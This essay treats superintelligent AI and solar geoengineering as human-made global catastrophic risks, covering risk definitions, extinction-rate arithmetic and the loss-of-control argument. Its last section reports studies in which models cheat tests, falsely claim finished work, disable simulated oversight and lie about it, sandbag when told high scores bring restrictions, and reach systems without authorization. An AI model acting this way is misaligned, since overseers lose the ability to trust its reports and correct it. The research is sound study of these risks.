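# Superintelligent AI and Solar Geoengineering as Human-Made Global Catastrophic Risks

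## What a global catastrophic risk is, and how AI and geoengineering joined the list

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. Some of these risks are natural, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. Others, such as nuclear war, are human-made (anthropogenic), meaning they start from something people do or build, on purpose or by accident. Researchers also speak of emerging risks, which come from things so new or changing so fast that past frequencies are little guide to how likely they are.

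Artificial superintelligence and large-scale solar geoengineering are both human-made and are emerging at the same time. Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Neither exists yet at full scale. Both attract interest because they could do a great deal of good, but neither has a track record, whereas humans have always lived with asteroids and volcanoes.

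### What counts as a catastrophe

The term "global catastrophic risk" has no precise, agreed definition. The most quoted threshold comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that might kill a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. According to estimates in Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, the Black Death, though a regional disaster, killed about a tenth of the people then alive, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 3 to 6%. The 1918 pandemic, the worst of the twentieth century, would therefore fall below the threshold.

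Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp, writing about solar geoengineering, use a stricter test that requires both the loss of 10 to 25% of humanity and the disruption of a critical system. A critical system is one that people depend on to stay alive, such as the food supply. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, by Shahar Avin and colleagues, also uses this idea, sorting scenarios by the critical systems they affect, how the harm spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that let it happen. The extra condition suits geoengineering because most deaths from a disturbed climate would come through failed harvests and the conflicts that follow, and a death count alone leaves out that mechanism.

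Other definitions have no numerical threshold. The definition used by the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) covers any catastrophe that could kill a significant fraction of the world's population or cause disruption far outside historical experience.

An existential risk is worse because it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Definitions of this term also vary. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, uses it only for events after which humanity no longer exists, and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined it, defines it slightly differently.

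How much the distinction matters is as much a moral question as a factual one. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* compared a disaster that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. It argued that losing the last 1% matters more than losing the first 99%, because survivors could have at least two trillion descendants over 10,000 years if the population holds steady. Anyone who accepts this argument will give preventing extinction far higher priority than preventing any lesser disaster. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complain in *Democratising Risk* that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions of this sort, and that these assumptions affect which risks researchers prioritise.

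The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), an Oxford policy brief by Nick Beckstead, Nick Bostrom and five co-authors, discusses both AI and geoengineering. It singles out synthetic biology and general AI as threats to the survival of the human race, but not geoengineering. A reader who cares only about extinction could therefore accept everything in the brief and still give geoengineering little attention.

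### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) repeats the usual formula for risk, which multiplies the size of the damage by the probability that it occurs. The paper adds that damage on this scale deserves attention even when the probability seems low. In practice, it helps to divide the damage into hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

Suppose a garden path freezes overnight. The ice is the hazard. Exposure is who walks on the path before the ice melts. Vulnerability is how badly a fall would hurt them. An eighty-year-old may break a hip in a fall that a ten-year-old would get up from. The householder can salt the path, send visitors round the back, or give the eighty-year-old an arm to hold.

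The Global Challenges Foundation saw no current prospect of making a supervolcanic eruption less likely. It recommended stockpiling food and relying more on foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and insects, which would reduce vulnerability to an eruption. With AI and geoengineering, people would create the hazard themselves and could in principle choose not to. Exposure to both is hard to reduce, because solar geoengineering would act on the whole atmosphere and so affect everyone, and a superintelligent system with access to the world's computer networks would have a similar reach.

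### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

In 2018, the Global Challenges Foundation drew a common distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI does the one job engineers designed and trained it to do, such as filtering spam or driving a car. AGI could solve an unfamiliar problem as well as a human or better.

Today's leading AI systems fit the scheme badly. A single model now writes software, translates and works through mathematical problems, so it is far from narrow, but experts disagree about whether any current system is general. A general AI might only match a competent professional in each field, and that alone could disrupt labour markets and military balances. A superintelligence would far outperform the best specialists in almost every field, presumably including the design of further AI systems.

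Superintelligence could follow soon after human-level AI. In the expert survey that the Foundation cited, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would perform most tasks as well as a human by 2050. The median estimate for superintelligence was at least a 5% chance within two years of that point and a 50% chance within thirty. The survey predates today's systems, so the 2050 date deserves little weight now. The uncertainty about the interval still matters, because governments would have much less time to respond if it were two years rather than thirty.

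Superintelligence appears on lists of catastrophic risks mainly because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A slightly wrong aim makes a spam filter lose some mail, but the Foundation's reviewers worried that a superintelligent system would pursue such an aim very competently and treat human attempts to stop it as a threat.

### Reflecting sunlight and removing carbon

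"Geoengineering" covers two sets of techniques with little in common beyond their purpose. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air. People can do this by planting forests, running machines that capture it chemically, or burning plant matter for electricity and storing the carbon dioxide released. Solar geoengineering reflects some sunlight back into space without removing carbon dioxide. Its most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or other carriers would add reflective particles, or gases that form them, to the upper atmosphere.

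Catastrophic-risk researchers concentrate on solar geoengineering, and the Global Challenges Foundation's 2018 report contains most of their reasons. Some estimates put its direct cost as low as $10 billion a year, which a single country, or even a very rich individual, could pay without anyone else's agreement. That figure excludes the emission cuts that would have to accompany it, but a reckless actor could skip those. The Foundation also called it the only known technique for quickly halting or reversing the rise in temperature. But it has to be maintained. If it stopped suddenly after masking a good deal of warming, temperatures would rise too fast for people or ecosystems to adapt, which researchers call termination shock.

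Carbon removal has none of these features to the same degree. No method yet works on a large enough scale for a single actor to abruptly change the climate. Stopping a removal programme would not undo its past effects, provided the carbon stays stored. Governments can already discuss carbon removal in several international bodies, including the UN climate convention.

The climate chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* warns that burning plant matter and capturing the carbon on a large scale would reduce natural habitats and so raise the risk of ecological collapse. The danger comes from the amount of land the method needs, and it would develop slowly enough for people to notice.

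### How the two came onto the lists

People worried about dangerous inventions long before the lists existed. Beckstead and colleagues named the mathematician John von Neumann and the judge Richard Posner among those who had raised the concern earlier. Their 2014 brief discussed AI and geoengineering together with synthetic biology and distributed manufacturing (making products, including weapons, without central factories). Baum (2014) also paired AI and geoengineering, as technologies that could bring great benefits but could fail catastrophically.

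The brief's reasons for concern about the two technologies were partly the same. Either might put enormous power in the hands of one country. A state, or some smaller actor, might start cooling the planet alone once warming hurt it enough, and according to the brief, the means were already within reach. A state that controlled highly advanced AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others. Another Oxford text, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, also stressed the power of individual countries to alter the global climate.

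Beckstead and colleagues made a stronger case for accidental catastrophe from AI than from geoengineering. They described how a capable AI system might pursue its goal in a destructive way that nobody foresaw, and cited a survey in which leading AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 7%. For geoengineering, they named drought, acid rain and ozone depletion and noted that the consequences are poorly understood, but they did not explain how any of those effects could cause deaths on the scale of their other examples. They included geoengineering largely because of the unknowns, which are a reason to study it but a rather weak basis for ranking it as a global catastrophic risk.

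They also put a price on the whole group. Take a yearly world product of $70 trillion and discount the future at 3%, and all future economic activity is worth over $2,000 trillion today. Assume a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe this century, or about 0.1% a year, and suppose that it would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is then

$2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 = $200 billion a year.

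The arithmetic is correct, but the result rises and falls with the 10% estimate, which is uncertain. That estimate comes from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were not a random sample.

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, published by the Global Challenges Foundation in February 2015, includes AI but not geoengineering. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong looked for risks whose worst impact is for practical purposes infinite, but conceded that none of the twelve was likely to lead directly to such an impact. They listed AI as an emerging risk, alongside synthetic biology, nanotechnology and "unknown consequences". They left out risks if the impact was too limited, if no countermeasure would work, or if another heading already covered them. The last reason would fit geoengineering, since extreme climate change has its own heading.

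Geoengineering came up again in 2016, when Cotton-Barratt and colleagues devoted a chapter to its risks. In a passage quoted by International Business Times, they argued for watching emerging technologies because people understand them less well than older dangers, and because a handful could create "unprecedented risks to civilisation and the biosphere alike". They expected AI to cause massive disruption only "in the longer run". BioEdge reported that they considered pandemics, natural or engineered, and nuclear war the most likely threats over the next five years. According to Gizmodo, they ranked a geoengineering disaster and disruption from AI lower, along with runaway climate change. Co-author Sebastian Farquhar said unlikely threats deserved attention because a single one would be enough to change the world permanently.

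Geoengineering has not had a consistent place in lists of global catastrophic risks. *Existential Risk* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017) grouped it with extreme climate change and gave AI a separate heading. According to PreventionWeb's summary, *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017), the Foundation's report of that year ended with an article on AI. The summary does not mention geoengineering.

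AI and geoengineering were most prominent on such lists in 2018, when the Global Challenges Foundation sorted ten key risks into current risks from human action, natural catastrophes and emerging risks. It listed AI, nanotechnology, geoengineering and unknown risks as emerging. Its report had two chapters each on solar geoengineering and AI, one on the danger and one on its governance. The foundation argued for attention to emerging risks by pointing out that nobody had known of nuclear weapons or climate change a hundred years earlier, and that the late response to climate change had made matters considerably worse.

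Two years later, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) dropped geoengineering and listed AI as the only emerging risk. The paragraph explaining the categories gives no reason for the change and is otherwise little altered. It still refers to "those technologies" in the plural, and the introduction still mentions ten key risks, although the contents page now lists eight. This looks more like an editorial cut than a finding that the danger had shrunk. The Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) included short pieces on nanotechnology, quantum computing and the formation of a nearby black hole, but neither it nor the 2022 edition had a chapter on geoengineering.

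Other lists also have no separate category for geoengineering. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed global catastrophic risks for the American research organisation RAND, with teams for AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Foundation's newest list, by Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025) in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, has five headings: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids, and AI in military decision-making. It has no separate heading for superintelligence either.

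## Natural and human-made risks, and what humanity's survival so far shows

Humanity has so far survived every natural hazard it has met. This record puts a surprisingly tight limit on how likely natural extinction can be, but almost no limit on the danger from a new technology.

### The survival record

Nobody can measure how often *Homo sapiens* goes extinct, because it has never happened. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead estimates how high the yearly chance of natural extinction could be before our survival to date became hard to believe. This limit covers all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones that we could miss if we estimated the chance of extinction from each hazard separately and added up the results.

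Suppose that natural extinction has the same small chance m of happening every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − m, and the chance of getting through t years in a row is very nearly

exp(−mt).

Fossils from Ethiopia put the age of anatomically modern humans at about 200,000 years, so t = 200,000. If m were 1 in 14,000, mt would be about 14.3, and the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million (about 0.0000006). If m were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, which is low but plausible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are therefore nearly certain that the true rate is below 1 in 14,000, and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000. These rates are equivalent to about 0.7% and 0.1% per century.

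The 10% is the chance of surviving this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is that high. The latter would also depend on how plausible such a rate seemed before anyone looked at the record.

An earlier starting point gives a longer record and a tighter bound:

| Starting point | Length of record | Yearly rate that makes survival 10% likely | Yearly rate that makes survival one-in-a-million |
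|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row should be read with some caution because it assumes that our species faces the same extinction rate as the genus as a whole. The genus has lasted 2 million years, but most of its species have not, and *Homo habilis* died out after about 700,000 years.

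If the rate m varied, the formula still limits its average over the period. But a rise in the last hundred years could easily have little effect on an average over 200,000 years.

### Whether we are just lucky survivors

Anyone who does this calculation will find that humanity has survived, whatever the true extinction rate, because otherwise nobody would be around to do it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised this worry about events that would destroy the Earth. They argued that the planet's long survival gives a false sense of security, because observers can only live in places that happen to have escaped destruction. They avoided this problem by using the ages of planets, and calculated an upper limit of one such event per billion years.

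Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the same worry could weaken their own bound. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before they could study their own past. Then they recalculated how well each extinction rate fits the evidence, counting only histories in which humans take that step before dying out. They tried four versions:

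- The step comes by chance, at a constant rate.
- It comes by chance, at a rate that rises over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- It consists of several smaller steps in sequence.
- It takes a fixed length of time, with no luck involved.

With a constant rate, the bounds change little. However slow the step, the 1-in-14,000 bound loosens by a factor of about 1.2, and the 1-in-87,000 bound by less than 2. To see why, suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. Nearly all such species would die out before they had any scientists. The few that did get scientists would get them early, because species that would have got them late would already have died out. Those scientists would typically look back on about 1,000 years of history, far less than our 200,000.

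The argument fails if science takes a fixed time to develop. If it always takes 200,000 years, every species with scientists has survived at least that long, so we can't infer anything about m from its record. The rising-rate and several-step versions also fail if they are tuned so that science can almost never develop early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such tuning implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, their formula puts the chance of humanity lasting 200,000 years at roughly 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who defends that rate must think it even less likely that science could have arrived early, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that anybody can be so sure. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so human development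 evidently does not follow a fixed timetable.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) thinks the record needs no correction. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would have existed whether or not humans survived. She learns that humans have lasted 200,000 years and applies exp(−mt) without adjustment. Human scientists have the same evidence, except that they know they are the humans, and Thomas cannot see how that could be relevant to the extinction rate.

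Thomas also argues that the corrected calculation is mistaken because it assumes from the start that humans reached science before extinction, and so discards the evidence that this fact provides. When he restores that evidence, the formula becomes exp(−mt) multiplied by the chance that science arrives within 200,000 years if humans survive that long. The second factor is the same for every m, so it doesn't affect comparisons between extinction rates.

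Thomas concedes that part of his argument is controversial because it depends on how people should reason from their own existence. But survivorship bias seriously weakens the bound only if Thomas is wrong and science could also almost never have developed early, which is a lot to assume.

Evidence from other species provides a further check on the bound. Whether a mammal species died out ten million years ago has little to do with whether humans are here to study it, so this evidence mostly avoids survivorship bias. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. These figures are consistent with the bound,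 as are the known frequencies of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions large enough to threaten extinction.

### Eighty years instead of 200,000

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Put t = 80 into the same formula and ask which rate would make survival 10% likely:

exp(−80m) = 0.1, so m ≈ 2.3/80 ≈ 0.029.

At the 10% level, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 2.9% a year. A catastrophe with that annual rate has a 94% chance of happening within a century. For natural extinction, the same test ruled out rates above about 0.1% a century.

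Superintelligence and large-scale solar geoengineering have no track record, so t = 0 and exp(−mt) equals 1 whatever m is. The method therefore cannot rule out any value of m. Humanity's survival of every earlier invention tells us little about an invention that could kill everyone, because most earlier ones, like the printing press, could not have done so however badly things went.

None of this is evidence that the new risks are high. A short record is consistent with both high and low risk, so other evidence is needed to tell which it is. For example, if an electric toothbrush went on sale a year ago, humanity's survival since then excludes, at the 10% level, only a yearly chance above 90% that the toothbrush causes extinction. People can still judge it safe because they know how toothbrushes work.

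*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) describes a formula that estimates the yearly probability of something that has never happened as 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without it. For natural extinction, with n = 200,000, this gives about 0.0002%. For nuclear weapons, with n = 77, it gives about 0.4%, more than a thousand times as much. The whole gap comes from the difference in n. The formula would even give a harmless one-year-old technology a 33% chance of ending humanity this year. According to Baum, this kind of reasoning has contributed significantly to studies that rank natural risks far below human-made ones.

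Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that this comparison is much more speculative. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of those odds makes the chance of extinction that year about 1 in 3,000, over four times the 1-in-14,000 bound on natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year. Averaged over the 80 years of the nuclear age, the risk from that crisis is 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the 1-in-87,000 bound but above the 1-in-870,000 one. The example makes a higher human-made risk plausible but falls far short of establishing it.

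In a more guarded review of the research, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) considers extinction from threats unrelated to human activity extremely unlikely. He finds far greater uncertainty about human-made threats and thinks it unclear whether nuclear war or environmental damage could plausibly kill everybody.

### Baum's objection

Baum objects to using humanity's 200,000 years of survival to dismiss natural catastrophes. He does not dispute that this record is evidence, but it shows only that humans avoided extinction. Humanity would still have survived if a disaster had killed half of all humans 100,000 years ago, or if many disasters had each killed a tenth, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

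He is most concerned with the collapse of civilization, by which he means a large loss of culture and technology, with or without a large loss of life. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old. By the arithmetic above, even an unbroken record of that length would exclude only collapse rates above about 1 in 4,300 a year at the 10% level. If modern industrial civilization is 200 years old, its record excludes only rates above about 1.2% a year, or 68% a century. The record is therefore nearly as uninformative about the collapse of a society like ours as it is about nuclear weapons.

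How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be. Baum gives each catastrophe a moral weight, where 1 means as bad as extinction and 0 means negligible by comparison. Someone who cares mainly about the very distant future, and who expects survivors to rebuild, will give collapse a weight near 0, so the extinction record covers most of what matters to them. Someone who counts only the near future might give the death of half of humanity a weight of about 0.5. Bostrom and Toby Ord, a co-author of the survival-record paper, have both argued that survivors would very probably recover. Baum and colleagues were less optimistic in a more detailed study. No advanced global civilization has ever collapsed, so there is little evidence for either view.

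Baum also doubts that m has stayed constant. Natural hazards have probably changed little, since it would be an odd coincidence if they had intensified just as people started building cities. But people have changed enormously, and this has changed their exposure and vulnerability to those hazards.

Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. The Carrington event, a burst of material from the Sun, disrupted telegraph systems in 1859. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once in 100 years to once in 500, so *Homo sapiens* has presumably lived through at least several hundred. They did practically no harm before there was electrical equipment. A similar storm today could disable power grids, satellites and pipelines. Some studies estimate trillions of dollars in damage and a recovery of several years. Those studies do not suggest that civilization would collapse, but he points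 out that nobody has examined the question directly.

Nuclear weapons add another way for an asteroid to cause disaster, one that did not exist in the Stone Age. Every few years or decades, a small asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with the force of a nuclear weapon. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid set off some kind of military reaction, and he fears that commanders could mistake such an explosion for an attack and start a nuclear war.

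Change has also made people safer in some ways. The human population is larger and more widely spread, medicine is better, and astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids. Baum claims that we cannot learn from deep history whether these changes matter more than the ones that increased risk. He finds only one natural catastrophe that human activity makes no difference to, a nearby exploding star, and suggests that researchers might do better to drop the distinction between natural and human-made risks.

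Much of the original argument still holds. Baum agrees that, given the record, natural catastrophes that nobody could survive are very unlikely to be frequent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also limited their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they calculated how much a risk must have grown to exceed it. If natural disease now had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 on the most cautious bound, or by at least 870 on the tightest, so nearly all of the risk would come from how people now live.

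The two sides could agree on most of the facts about extinction and still label them differently. Baum would call the extra danger part of a natural risk that previous work has underestimated, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would attribute it to human activity. Either way, even if natural extinction is rare, it doesn't follow that natural catastrophes can be ignored.

### Where natural ends and human-made begins

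Sorting risks by whether people cause the triggering event is a simple rule, but some cases strain it.

Under the rule, a virus that jumps from a bat to a villager and then spreads around the world by plane is a natural risk, because the jump could have happened 50,000 years ago. Back then, however, the virus might have killed one isolated group and died out with it, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find. Baum infers that humanity's survival so far is consistent with even a high present chance of extinction from natural pandemics. This does not show that the chance is high, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction.

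ÓhÉigeartaigh classes natural pandemics as "endogenous", his term for threats that human activity causes or is closely linked to, because contact between people, and between people and their environment, plays a large part in spreading disease. He cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. People can also make diseases more likely to jump from animals to humans by farming animals in crowded sheds or moving into places where wild animals live.

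If the same virus escaped from a laboratory freezer, the risk would be human-made, although the virus would be unchanged and doctors would treat patients in the same way. The distinction still matters for prevention, because governments can tighten laboratory rules or stop the research. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) started from an estimate that accidents in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year of causing a global pandemic. They doubled it to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to include research in other countries, which gives a fiftyfold range of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

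Estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens, whether released deliberately or by accident, rest mostly on opinion. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (2022) reports results from the 2008 Oxford conference survey. Participants put the chance of a pandemic killing over a billion people by 2100 at 5% for a natural pathogen and 10% for an engineered one. For extinction, they put it at 0.05% and 2%. They evidently thought that human design made the most difference to the worst outcomes, but they had no record of engineered pandemics to base this on.

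Greenhouse warming is easier to classify. It is human-made, even though nobody burns coal in order to heat the planet, because the rule classifies a danger by what starts it, regardless of intent. An AI system that pursues a slightly wrong aim would be a human-made danger for the same reason. Warming also shows that human activity can remove a natural hazard. People have lived through one or two cycles of ice ages and warmer periods, but no civilization has lived through a full cycle. According to studies that Baum cites, greenhouse gas emissions will probably extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years.

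A volcanic eruption during a solar geoengineering programme is the case hardest to classify as natural or human-made. The eruption itself would be natural, but its effect on the climate would depend on what people had already put into the stratosphere and what they did next. Laakso, Kokkola and colleagues (2016), in *Radiative and climate impacts of a large volcanic eruption*, simulated an eruption the size of Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which they took to have released 8.5 million tonnes of sulphur. Their simulated programme was already injecting 8 million tonnes a year.

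In the simulations, the eruption and the sulphur injections together did not cause dangerous cooling. The eruption produced fewer and larger particles than it would have in a clean stratosphere, and the sulphur cleared faster. When the injections continued, the eruption's peak effect on the Earth's energy balance was about 21% smaller than without a programme. When the operators stopped injecting immediately, it was about 32% smaller. In that case, the eruption caused only a third of the usual cooling, which lasted 12 months instead of more than 40. Laakso and colleagues conclude that observations of past eruptions such as Pinatubo do not directly apply to an eruption during geoengineering. Starting a programme would therefore make the record of past eruptions less useful for predicting the effects of future ones.

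A stratospheric aerosol injection programme lasting many decades would probably coincide with at least one large sulphur-rich eruption, according to *Volcanic Eruptions During Deployment*, part of a research roadmap by Reflective. The roadmap treats the cooling from such an eruption as a fairly minor concern, because operators could pause or move their injections to compensate. Ash might ground the aircraft, but a gap in injections would have to last more than several months to have an appreciable effect, and Iceland's 2010 eruption disrupted European flights for only about ten days. Eruptions rich in halogens, such as chlorine, are more worrying because they could destroy a good deal of ozone. The programme might also be depleting ozone, and researchers have barely studied the combined effect.

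## The argument that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe

The best-known argument that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. People can build AI that is far more capable than humans.
2. They may build it before anyone can reliably give it the aims they intend.
3. An AI system with other aims would have a reason to gain power, and the means to do it.
4. Humans could not correct the system in time.

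If all four are true, the result is what researchers call loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

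The conclusion depends on all four premises, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Someone who gives each premise 80% should put the chance of loss of control at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Someone who also gives the first three premises 80% but gives the fourth only 5% should put it at about 2.6%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show that people who agree on most of the argument can reach very different estimates of the risk. A sceptic has to be very confident that at least one premise is false to consider the risk negligible.

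Evidence from today's systems supports the second premise most directly. It also supports parts of the first and third, but the fourth still rests almost entirely on extrapolation.

### Whether people can build it

The human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. An AI system has neither limit, and engineers can run as many copies of it as their computers can support. It would be surprising if the brain were the most capable thinking machine that physics allows.

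In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. Those machines would design better ones still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the general worry back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863.

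Some prominent researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. The leading systems grew out of language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text alone cannot teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that such models imitate patterns in their training data and fail unpredictably on cases unlike those in the data.

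The uneven record that Bengio and colleagues described in February 2026 provides some support for both. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet they struggled to count objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about language models, their objection doesn't refute the first premise, which is about AI of any kind. Superintelligence would only be delayed until somebody found a better method, and LeCun is himself looking for one. The delay might also be short, since lists of what AI systems fail at go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described its new model GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This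 is a company's account of its own product, and the ability it describes falls well short of superintelligence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems can only repeat what they have read.

An intelligence explosion is a further and more doubtful claim. It requires AI to take over the work of improving AI. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement (Clark, 2026). This is one well-informed person's judgement, which he describes as reluctant.

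Even fully automated research might not produce an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Research also needs chips, electricity and money, which take time to obtain however capable the AI is. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in the World Commerce Review, frames the question as whether self-improvement can outweigh these diminishing returns. In the economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, two feedback loops could help overcome them. Advances in one field of research make other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research.

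Toby Ord thinks such models make the most extreme outcome look too easy to reach. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that growth can head towards infinity within a finite time only if the time needed for each turn of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

To see why, suppose that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before. The first takes 12 months to build, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. The total can never exceed 24 months, because

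12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24,

so an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. Now suppose that experiments and training runs always take at least a month. Growth then settles at one doubling a month. That is a long way from infinity, but it would still multiply capability by about 4,000 in a year. Physical bottlenecks therefore rule out the mathematical extreme much more easily than they rule out a change too fast for governments to follow. The doubling itself is an assumption, and nobody has yet observed a full turn of the loop without human researchers in it.

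### Whether it would have the intended aims

Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding the behaviour they like and then testing the result, rather than by writing its aims into it line by line. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that differ from what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* focuses on the same problem.

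Training can go wrong because the reward is a poor measure of what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback rewarded AI systems for answers that looked right. The systems became better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

Training can also go wrong when the reward is fine but the system learns the wrong goal from it. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still moved around competently, but it ignored the coin and went to the old place. This kind of failure is worrying in a more powerful system because its abilities carry over to new situations without the intended aim.

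Today's leading models often behave in ways nobody intended. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites figures from the models' developers. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples.

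Other experiments have produced behaviour closer to the loss-of-control scenario. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In other tests, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that AI agents also reached external computer systems without authorization during tests in 2026 that did not use such set-ups.

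Many of these experiments encourage bad behaviour. A model given an impossible task can't succeed honestly, and a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" is arguably following instructions when it disables oversight. Cheating on a test is also very different from having a lasting plan to take power. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model had limited misalignment in some contexts but no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals.

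Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) repeated the company's judgement that its most capable general-access model posed very low alignment risk, and found no new cause for concern in Opus 5. The system card for the next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was more guarded, and referred to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

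Developers can reply that alignment is improving, and by their measurements it is. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI might also speed up alignment research, so that safety keeps pace with capability.

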